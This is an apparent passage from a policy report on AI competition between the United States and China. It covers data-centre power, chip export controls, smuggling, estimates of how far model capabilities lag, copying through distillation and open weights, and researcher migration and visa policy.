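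The government has also begun to invest directly. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. In November 2025 the Department of Energy announced a $1 billion loan to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. Both commitments are large by the standards of American industrial policy, but together they come to little more than 1% of what the five companies plan to spend in 2026.

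A more public effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump announced in November 2025. The Department of Energy is building a central AI platform for scientific research, using supercomputers at its national laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, will host two of them with Nvidia and Oracle. The larger is due to have 100,000 Nvidia chips, about a quarter of the number in the gigawatt example. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, expected one machine in 2026 and another in 2028.

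The mission gives American scientists computing power that few universities could buy, but it adds little to the race to train frontier models. Critics say much of its budget comes from cuts to other science, which pushes researchers towards subjects the administration favours. Applicants had only six weeks to write proposals and must produce data that companies can use privately.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order that The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as inaugurating "The Era of Super Intelligence". Agencies must now say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Trump signed the order on the same day that AI companies agreed to a voluntary safety accord. The order changes terminology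 but does not supply chips or power. It may cause confusion, because "superintelligence" usually has a much stricter meaning.

### China: plenty of power, too few chips

China generated about a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think China has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. Chinese officials can also speed up permits and override local opposition, which American officials mostly can't.

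China's government has planned where much of the country's compute should go. Since 2022 it has been developing a national computing network, "East Data, West Computing", with eight regional hubs. Several are in inland provinces where land and electricity are cheap, and they take on work from the crowded eastern cities. Some provinces also subsidise electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips, which typically need more power to do the same work.

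One of the network's data centre clusters is at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Huawei's AI data centre there has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Its capacity is equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips, roughly that of the world's largest site in September 2024. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported in August 2026 that only three of the 60 or so largest AI sites were in China. The country's share of AI supercomputing power was higher, at about 15% in 2025, which suggests that it spreads its chips across smaller sites or that outsiders have missed some of the large ones.

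China trails the United States by much less in data-centre electricity use than in AI compute. ARI estimates that Chinese data centres of all kinds used 140 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with 184 to 231 in the United States. Many of the Chinese centres do ordinary computing work, so China couldn't simply switch them to AI. But it already knows how to build and power data centres on a huge scale.

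Most of the state's effort therefore goes into chips and adoption. The $47.5 billion package of 2024 was the third round of a national chip investment fund. The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. They also promote AI+, a programme to spread AI through industry, science and public services. In 2025 the government set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and 90% by 2030. Such targets could help Chinese chipmakers by creating steady demand.

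If Epoch's forecast for Huawei is right, money won't solve China's chip shortage before 2028. Once China can make enough good chips, though, it should be able to install them quickly, whereas the United States would still have to find electricity for each new site.

### Allies and the compute coalition

The United Arab Emirates comes first in the Carnegie ranking of ten countries, ahead of the United States. A large data centre there typically takes 22 months to go from approval to running its first chips, compared with 24 months in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The Emirati government can tell its state-owned utilities to prioritise AI. But the ranking is sensitive to small changes. One extra year of delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India.

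These estimates don't include the effects of the recent war with Iran. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. By one estimate, war insurance in the Gulf became 19 times as expensive, reaching $5 million for every $100 million of cover. In a scenario where a long war delays construction by a year, the UAE falls to sixth. Gulf governments also have close ties to China, which worries American officials who might otherwise be willing to let them host a large share of the world's compute.

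Europe is building more slowly. In June 2025, when Abilene received its first Nvidia chips, the European Commission had 76 expressions of interest in its "AI Gigafactories", a plan for up to five large data centres. By December, Abilene had about 100,000 chips running, and the Commission still hadn't asked for formal proposals. Even if it builds all five, with around 100,000 chips each, together they will have about as many chips as the single gigawatt site.

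Some European governments have done more to reduce delays. France has announced €109 billion of investment commitments, mostly private, and identified twelve sites that already have land permits. Britain's AI Growth Zones offer discounted electricity and could speed up grid connections by up to five years. If the Carnegie model is right, the faster connections are worth far more to a developer than the discount, and they cost the taxpayer less.

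Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and leading companies. The chips will need power, and one of the country's most important new power lines is eight years behind schedule. Japan has concentrated on making chips. In 2024 its government proposed more than 10 trillion yen of support for chips and AI by 2030, including money for Rapidus, a new company that hopes to compete with TSMC.

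Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States and its democratic partners to build compute together. They propose a loose network, with no formal organisation, whose members would approve one another's investments quickly, give one another preferential access to chips and do joint research on safety. Canada could contribute hydroelectric power, Australia solar power, and Norway money from its huge national investment fund. The United States generates far less electricity than China, but with its major allies and India it would be well ahead. They say they want democracies to host a larger share of the compute the world builds, not for the world to build it faster overall.

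The model supports only part of this plan. It gives governments good reason to shorten delays, but it can't show that democracies would outbuild China, because it doesn't cover China, and the country that comes first in it is an autocracy. The case for a coalition rests more on the physical and political limits to building everything in America.

Potential members may also have doubts. A country that hosts an American company's data centre can tax and regulate it, but doesn't control the models inside, and the company could stop updating them. Some governments are already making other arrangements, such as a joint venture between France and the UAE worth more than $30 billion.

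The United States would be taking a risk too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host AI compute to oil exporters, and argue that a country with even a few percent of the world's supply could do real damage by threatening to switch it off. They offer this as a reason for allies to build data centres, but those data centres would give the same power to any ally that later fell out with the United States.

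## Keeping a rival behind: chip controls, copying and theft

A country can extend its lead by slowing its rival down as well as by building faster. The United States tries to slow rivals mainly through export controls, which are legal limits on selling them advanced chips, chipmaking machines or remote computing. These controls are meant to raise the compute ratio, which is one country's AI compute divided by its rival's. They do much less to stop a rival from copying the leader, which can narrow the gap without changing the ratio.

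### Where the controls apply

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American controls, which began with finished chips. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. Nvidia went on selling China weaker chips, such as the H20. But a country that can't buy good chips can try to make them or rent time on chips elsewhere, so the United States has extended the controls to chipmaking machines, memory and, most recently, rented computing.

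The controls on machines limit how good China's own chips can be. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon, and shorter wavelengths allow finer circuits. China can't buy the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to use older ones and print the same layer several times, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. It expects TSMC to stay about twice as good until at least 2030.

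Chinese companies can't legally order advanced AI chips from TSMC either. But according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024.

In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls on China to high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it, enough for one to two million Huawei chips, which delayed the effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It also expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year: half with slower memory that suits only part of the work of running a model, a third with foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and only 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

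For years, US export controls did not cover rented computing. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore legally rent them in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia this way.

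A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. BIS (2026) gives its purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chips. The law firm behind Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
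- Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The training run in the earlier example, which took 65 days on 16,000 chips, would take nearly four years on that many.

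The rule depends on what suppliers know about a data centre's customers, so a Chinese company could conceal its role by renting through a local company. It could also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected sites, since the rule counts sites together only if they share work over a network. This would work poorly for training a large model but reasonably well for serving one to customers, because each request needs relatively few chips.

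The same rule formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. It would have controlled exports of some model weights as well as chips, but BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system.

### The H200 and the smugglers

In December 2025 President Trump made a large exception to the controls by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. A BIS rule in January 2026 let officials approve sales case by case. Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

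The exception could have changed the compute ratio substantially. The Washington think tank IFP (2026) estimated that it might allow up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* gives a limit of 890,000 chips, enough to raise China's total processing power by over 250%. Both estimates imply much lower Chinese production than a later estimate by Epoch AI, which puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so by Epoch AI's estimate, 890,000 H200s would roughly match Huawei's output for the year.

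Few Nvidia H200 chips reached mainland China. In July commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. By then the main obstacle was that Beijing required its own import licences. It approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company had to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland.

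Nvidia stopped selling licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong at the time, waiting for Beijing's approval. Their combined processing power is about two-thirds that of Huawei's output for 2026.

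Other chips reach China illegally. Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. No one knows how much smuggled compute China has, which is one reason estimates of the compute ratio vary so much.

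### What the compute ratio counts

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), the writer Dan Wang says the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but he doesn't explain how he got the figure. Other estimates range from three times to nearly fifty times, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | US advantage | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 3 to 1 | AI chips in each country at the end of 2025 (14.3 million and 4.6 million), however powerful they are |
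| Wang | 7 to 1 | Total compute capacity in November 2026 |
| A study cited by Anthropic | 11 to 1 | Compute each country could use if the United States tightened its controls |
| McGuire | 25 to 1 | Nvidia's output in 2026 compared with Huawei's |
| Epoch AI | 26 to 1 | The same, from a later estimate |
| IFP | 21 to 49 to 1 | Compute produced in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling |

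Anthropic quotes McGuire's estimate that Huawei will make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. He multiplied the performance of each company's planned chips by the number it might make, generously assuming two million for Huawei. With his central assumption of one million, the figure falls below 3%. Epoch AI also estimated just under 4%, using memory supplies instead. The roughly 200-fold gap in the previous section is larger because it counts only Huawei chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

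None of these production figures is a ratio between countries. Nvidia sells its chips worldwide, and Google and Amazon also make their own. Chinese companies use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia shipped an estimated 2.2 million AI chips in China in 2025, more than all the Chinese chipmakers combined. A ratio of about seven to one in total compute is therefore compatible with a ratio of 25 to one in production.

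Export controls are only one reason China has less compute. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies, especially startups, also lack capital. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend little mainly because they can't get the chips. Both are probably right, since investors have less reason to fund a company that can't buy the chips it needs. But if the lack of capital matters more, ending the controls would close less of the gap.

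### Do the controls help China's chipmakers?

Some critics argue that the controls strengthen China's chip industry by removing its toughest competitor. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, made a version of this argument for years. He called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia had a lot of money at stake, but some evidence supports him.

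Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chipmakers took 41% of their home market in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell to 55% from the 95% it claimed before the controls. It also reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, some of which it can spend on developing better chips. China may also be catching up in memory. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts the country one generation behind, because the Chinese company CXMT is now shipping the kind of high-bandwidth memory that South Korea's SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024.

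Software could improve in the same way. When Chinese AI companies have to use Huawei's chips, they find faults that Huawei can fix, much as American companies have done for Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks this process has only just begun. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete the training run and went back to Nvidia.

However, most of these figures measure the number of chips or money, and Huawei's compute is growing much more slowly than its sales. The chip it released in 2026 has less processing power than its best chip of 2025. Anthropic adds that China's heavy state spending on chips began years before the controls did. Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

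The controls also affect Huawei in opposite ways. A ban on finished chips gives it customers it might not otherwise have, but bans on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips it can make for them. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, extra demand does little to raise its output. The critics' argument should therefore become stronger as Chinese memory production grows. Even on optimistic assumptions about memory, though, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028.

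Beijing's treatment of the H200 is also evidence against Huang's view. In December 2025, McGuire thought China was refusing the weaker H20 to get permission to buy something better. The US then allowed sales of the H200, but China kept most of those chips out too. Beijing seems willing to protect its chipmakers even if this hurts its AI companies, so lifting the American controls might not win back much of the market for Nvidia. The controls may have helped make Beijing willing to do this, since a supplier that has cut off sales once could do so again.

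### How far behind Chinese models are

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

The choice of tests explains the difference. DeepSeek V4 scored 96 or 97% on three mathematics competitions, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, sometimes unintentionally, because the questions end up in the training data. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results, so its estimate is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's.

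CAISI combines the results by assigning each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, where the chance that the model succeeds is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then puts ability on a scale where an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 12. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it more than 90% of the time.

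Turning that difference into months requires another choice, because new models appear at irregular intervals. Suppose the leader released models scoring 100 in January and 120 in May, and the follower released one scoring 110 in September. The follower is eight months behind counting from January, or four counting from May. A straight line between the leader's two models passes 110 in March, which gives a gap of six months. The blogger scaling01 prefers fitting trend lines of this kind in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, as does CAISI.

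Epoch AI, using its own index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports a gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' best models, but a small difference in score can still take many months to close. All these estimates compare released models, so they miss any lead a company has with unreleased ones.

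### From a compute ratio to months

A simple formula gives the lead one would expect from compute alone. Suppose both countries' largest training runs grow g-fold each year and the leader's always uses R times as much compute. The follower reaches the leader's current level when its own training compute has grown R-fold, which takes t years, where gᵗ = R. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

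lead = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

With a ratio of 7 and fourfold yearly growth, the lead is 12 × 1.95 / 1.39, or about 17 months. The compute used for frontier training runs has in fact grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire, which makes little difference:

| Compute ratio | Yearly growth | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 17 months |
| 7 | 4.2 | 16 months |
| 11 | 4.2 | 20 months |
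| 7 | 2.5 | 25 months |

The last row uses the recent growth in computing capacity added worldwide each quarter, because training runs can't keep growing faster than the supply of chips. If growth slows, the follower needs longer to catch up, but the leader also gains less each month.

The measured lead of seven or eight months is about half of what the formula predicts. By the same formula, an eight-month lead at 4.2-fold annual growth implies a compute ratio of only 2.6.

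One reason is that a country's largest training run uses only part of its total compute. The United States has several frontier companies and many customers to serve, so any one training run gets a small share. If the largest American run used 5% of the country's compute and the largest Chinese run used 15% of China's, the ratio between the two runs would be 7 × 5 / 15, or about 2.3, and the expected lead would be seven months. These percentages are invented, but they show that a moderate difference in concentration could account for the whole gap.

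Developers trained the models of 2026 partly on chips they had installed earlier, and Wang writes that the gap in compute is still widening. If Wang is right, the lead in models should grow over the next year or two. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the lag could reach nine months and links it to export controls and a crackdown on copying.

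The formula also shows that it is hard to gain a long lead by adding chips. At 4.2-fold annual growth, each doubling of the ratio adds just under six months. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would need a ratio between 4.2 and 17.6 in the largest training runs, while the measured lead implies a ratio of 2.6. Stopping Chinese companies from copying American models might be easier than raising the ratio that far.

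### How a lead leaks

A follower can copy a leader's models or methods in several ways, most of which export controls on chips barely affect.

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The leader may have spent heavily on compute and expert time to teach its model to give good answers, and the follower gets examples of them for a small fraction of the cost. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of collecting outputs from American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping them, but it quotes a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that saves Chinese companies from building their own supply of training data.

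No one has measured how much distillation shortens the lead. If it let a Chinese company reach the same ability with half the compute, a compute ratio of 7 would have the same effect as one of 3.5, and the expected lead would fall from 16 months to between 10 and 11. Distillation has limits, because the copy learns mainly what the original model's outputs cover, and training it still takes compute. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, which distillation might explain. American officials have condemned the practice, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it.

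A follower can also download an open-weight model. Epoch AI finds that the best ones have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average since January 2026. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4, which is also open-weight, is twice as long, so the true gap may well be longer on tests that developers can't prepare for. Since many leading open-weight models are now Chinese, their release mostly benefits companies outside China, including American ones. It also spreads capabilities that the original developer can no longer control, and CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

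Published methods also help followers. In 2017, Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. A follower that reads such a paper can skip the failed experiments that came before it. Keeping methods secret would slow followers down, but it would also cut American developers off from one another's ideas and could discourage Chinese companies from publishing theirs.

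Theft of a model's weights would do the most immediate damage, because it would erase the lead over the thief whatever the compute ratio. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Chip controls would still matter, because using a stolen model at scale takes compute. The thief also couldn't learn from the weights how to train the next model, so it would start to fall behind again unless it could steal that one too.

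Staff who change employers take much of that missing knowledge with them. They know which methods worked and which expensive ideas failed, and they can often use it legally if they take no files or trade secrets. Wang notes that higher pay and better access to compute draw many Chinese researchers to American companies, so for now these moves may help the United States more than they hurt it.

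## Attracting and concentrating AI talent

AI researchers, like AI chips, are concentrated in a few places. AI World looked up the institutions behind every paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, the largest in the field, and found that the three main hubs were Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco. A country that hopes to be the first to build transformative AI has to persuade researchers to move to one of its hubs and stay there.

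ARI separates AI research scientists, who come up with new methods, from the research engineers who build the software for testing them, the data centre engineers who keep thousands of chips working together, and the product engineers who turn models into things people use. Most of the evidence is about research scientists, because they publish papers that outsiders can count.

### Why researchers gather

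Researchers need chips to test ideas for better training methods, so they go where the compute is. In his Freedom Frequency essay, Dan Wang writes that Chinese researchers also come to the United States for the colleagues. Companies keep many of their methods secret, and the easiest way to learn them is to work beside people who use them.

Some researchers also want to start companies. According to Fortune (2026), private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China. Chinese founders have to worry about the Communist Party too. Wang writes that they can't forget what happened to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, after the authorities cracked down on his businesses in 2020.

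Freedom to publish now probably favours China. American frontier companies have become secretive, while many Chinese ones publish their methods and model weights, which helps their researchers build their reputations. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution found that the median DeepSeek researcher's citations rose from 249 to 681 in about a year, although the group of researchers they counted also changed.

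China has become more attractive in other ways. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) points out that five or ten years ago a Chinese researcher had few chances to work at the frontier without going abroad. Now Chinese companies train models close to the frontier, and their staff can do that work at home in their own language.

### How compute and talent affect each other

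A rough formula shows why compute attracts talent:

research output = Cᵃ × L¹⁻ᵃ

Suppose the amount each researcher gets done is proportional to (C/L)^a, where C is compute, L is the number of researchers, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when research depends more on compute. By Wang's estimate, the United States has seven times as much compute as China, and by one count of conference authors, it has 32 top researchers for every 37 in China. The United States therefore has about eight times as much compute per researcher. If a is 0.5, the average researcher in the United States would get √8, or about 2.8, times as much done as one in China.

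American companies can therefore afford to pay researchers much more. The people they hire find better methods, which lead to better models. Those models bring in customers and investors, and the companies use the money to buy more chips, which attract more researchers. ARI cites alleged bonuses of up to $100 million for the most sought-after people. That is 0.2% of the cost of building the one-gigawatt data centre described earlier, so a researcher who made its chips even slightly more productive could be worth the money.

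Good researchers can also make up for a shortage of chips. A team that learns to train the same model with half the compute gains just under six months, the same as it would from doubling its chips. But the advantage lasts only until rivals learn the method, and the team probably needed a lot of chips to find it. So far talent has replaced only part of China's missing compute. Chinese engineers have worked hard on efficient methods, and China has more researchers than the United States, but its models still trail American ones by months.

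### Counting the researchers

The best-known measure is the Global AI Talent Tracker, produced by MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. It aims to show where top AI researchers come from and where they work. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes how MacroPolo sampled papers from NeurIPS, which accepts only about a fifth to a quarter of submissions, and looked up where each author had studied and worked. MacroPolo used the country of an author's first degree as a rough guide to origin.

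The Economist repeated the exercise for the 2025 conference. Sheehan and Zhuang checked which of the Chinese researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample had stayed in the United States. The Hoover study covers a single company, DeepSeek, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a commercial database of people who move between countries.

| Study | People counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|
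| MacroPolo, 2019 | 675 authors of 175 random NeurIPS papers | 59% worked at American institutions, 11% at Chinese ones |
| MacroPolo, 2022 | A sample of NeurIPS authors | 42% American, 28% Chinese |
| The Economist, 2025 | Almost 4,000 authors of 600 random NeurIPS papers | 32% American, 37% Chinese |
| Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025 | The 100 people in the 2019 sample with a Chinese first degree and an American affiliation | 87 were still at American institutions, 10 were at Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere |
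| Hoover Institution, 2026 | 356 authors of DeepSeek's seven main papers | 145 of the 271 with known careers had only worked or studied at Chinese institutions |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | AI authors and inventors outside China, including 220,520 in the United States | America's net inflow fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025 |

The number of authors at American institutions rose even as their share fell from 59% to 32%, because the conference grew so much. Scaling the samples up to every accepted paper, and counting people once for each paper, gives roughly 3,000 authors at American institutions in 2019 and 11,000 in 2025. The number at Chinese institutions rose from about 600 to 13,000 over the same period.

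Most of China's gain comes from people who never left. The Economist found that the share of authors with Chinese first degrees who were still in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68% in 2025. Among those who had earned graduate degrees abroad, the share who had returned to China also rose, from 12% to 28%.

Sheehan and Zhuang's result is compatible with those figures, because they followed only people who had already reached the United States. The country lost 13 of the 100 over six years, or a little over 2% a year. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points, but older evidence agrees with the result. According to CSET, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years. So the United States is good at keeping Chinese researchers but is getting worse at attracting them.

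Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. However, its chart shows net flow, which also falls when more people leave. The values are 12-month averages, so if they count people per month, the United States still gained about 300 scholars in 2025, down from nearly 4,000 a year at the peak. The database leaves out talent in China, so it can't show how many researchers China is attracting.

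The Hoover study also does not measure how many Chinese researchers go home. It reports that 70% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China, but anyone who works for DeepSeek is likely to live there. The study is more useful for checking the popular claim, made in Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, that DeepSeek's team was "entirely educated in China". In the Hoover data, nearly half of the authors with known careers had studied or held a position abroad, and 80 had an American affiliation.

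### What author counts miss

Author counts make China look stronger at building frontier models than it is. The people who train the best American models mostly don't publish their methods. By Stanford HAI's count, companies working without university partners produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those from 2024, although companies released a growing share of the notable models. Chinese academics also have more reason to submit papers to NeurIPS, because getting into a top conference helps them win promotion.

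Lists of company staff fill some of the gap. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, though the list includes designers, marketers and managers. According to a leaked list, about half of the researchers Meta hired for its "superintelligence lab" in 2025 came from China.

Totals also depend heavily on who counts as a researcher. The data firm Digital Science put the number of AI researchers in China at 30,000, more than in the United States, Britain and the EU combined, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025). Stanford HAI's database has seven times that many in the United States alone. Nearly half of Digital Science's Chinese total are students. That suggests China's pool will keep growing, but it has fewer experienced people than the total implies.

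### Visas, recruitment and pay

Most Chinese researchers arrive in the United States as students and can work for up to three years after a science degree. To stay longer, many need an H-1B visa, which an employer must sponsor. JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026) explains that the visa lasts three years and can be extended for three more, and that Congress caps the main programme at 65,000 visas a year. Many more people apply, so a lottery has often decided who gets one.

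In September 2025 President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers. Twenty states sued, and Judge Leo Sorokin struck the fee down in June 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). An appeals court refused to revive it in July. The administration then proposed a similar fee of $103,265 (Stoddard, 2026, *Trump administration proposes over $103K fee for new H-1B worker visas*). In September Trump renewed the original fee even though the courts had blocked it, and added other limits on hiring skilled foreigners (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*).

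The law firm Littler calls the fee a significant deterrent for employers, but its effect on frontier companies is probably small, because $100,000 is little to a company that pays its researchers millions. A startup, or a university hiring a junior researcher, would find it much harder to pay. The fee also applied mainly to people outside the United States, so most foreign students at American universities would not have been subject to it. It can't explain most of the fall in Stanford HAI's figures, because the fall began three years before the fee.

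Trouble with student visas may do more harm. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays and proposals since 2018 to ban Chinese students altogether. In 2025, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China. Fewer students now will mean fewer experienced researchers in five or ten years.

China uses talent programmes to recruit people individually. The Thousand Talents Program and its successors have offered signing bonuses of more than $400,000, according to ARI, along with housing and other benefits. The Economist reports that a newer scheme, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) and generous research grants. More researchers have returned to China since 2019, but those interviewed by The Economist gave the job market, interesting work and family as their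 reasons, so it's hard to tell how much the programmes contributed.

In October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign science and technology graduates apply without a job offer. The visa could widen China's talent pool, whose recent growth has come mostly from Chinese researchers, but newcomers would face a language barrier and limited access to chips.

Beijing is also making it harder for some AI staff and their families to leave China. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval to travel abroad. In September, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the requirement to some of their spouses and children, even for short trips. It is unclear how many families the requirement covers, but Newtalk says the list is likely to grow.

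New border rules also took effect on 15 September. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that citizens who break technology export rules may be barred from leaving the country if the authorities decide they have endangered industrial or technological security. Officials said the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. These measures could keep some experts in China but put others off returning, since a researcher in California may hesitate to accept a job in Beijing if it means asking permission for every holiday abroad.

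Britain and the EU spend much less on attracting talent than the largest companies do. In 2025 Britain announced a £54 million Global Talent Fund for researchers in several fields, less than one of the alleged $100 million bonuses. The European Commission set aside €500 million over three years to attract scientists in all fields. Even so, Britain had the second-largest net inflow of the 21 countries in Stanford HAI's data in 2025, at 5.2. Canada, Germany and India all lost more people than they gained.

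Company pay is the most effective way to move a particular person quickly, but much of it leaves the number of researchers in the United States unchanged, as when one Californian company hires a team from another. Such pay helps the country's position only when it attracts people from abroad, keeps them in the country or draws people in from other fields.

### Openness and security

American AI depends heavily on immigrants. Among NeurIPS 2025 authors at American institutions, about 35% had a first degree from China, the same share as from the United States. The share with Chinese first degrees was 27% in 2019 and 38% in 2022, according to Sheehan and Zhuang and to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. If the United States drove these researchers away, it would lose roughly a third of its top published researchers, and many would probably go to work for its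 main rival.

Officials who worry about leaks can point to people who trained in America and now lead Chinese AI. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon before founding Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The head of the state-controlled Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence used to work for Microsoft and Facebook (Washington Times, 2025). The 80 DeepSeek authors with American affiliations are the company's most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

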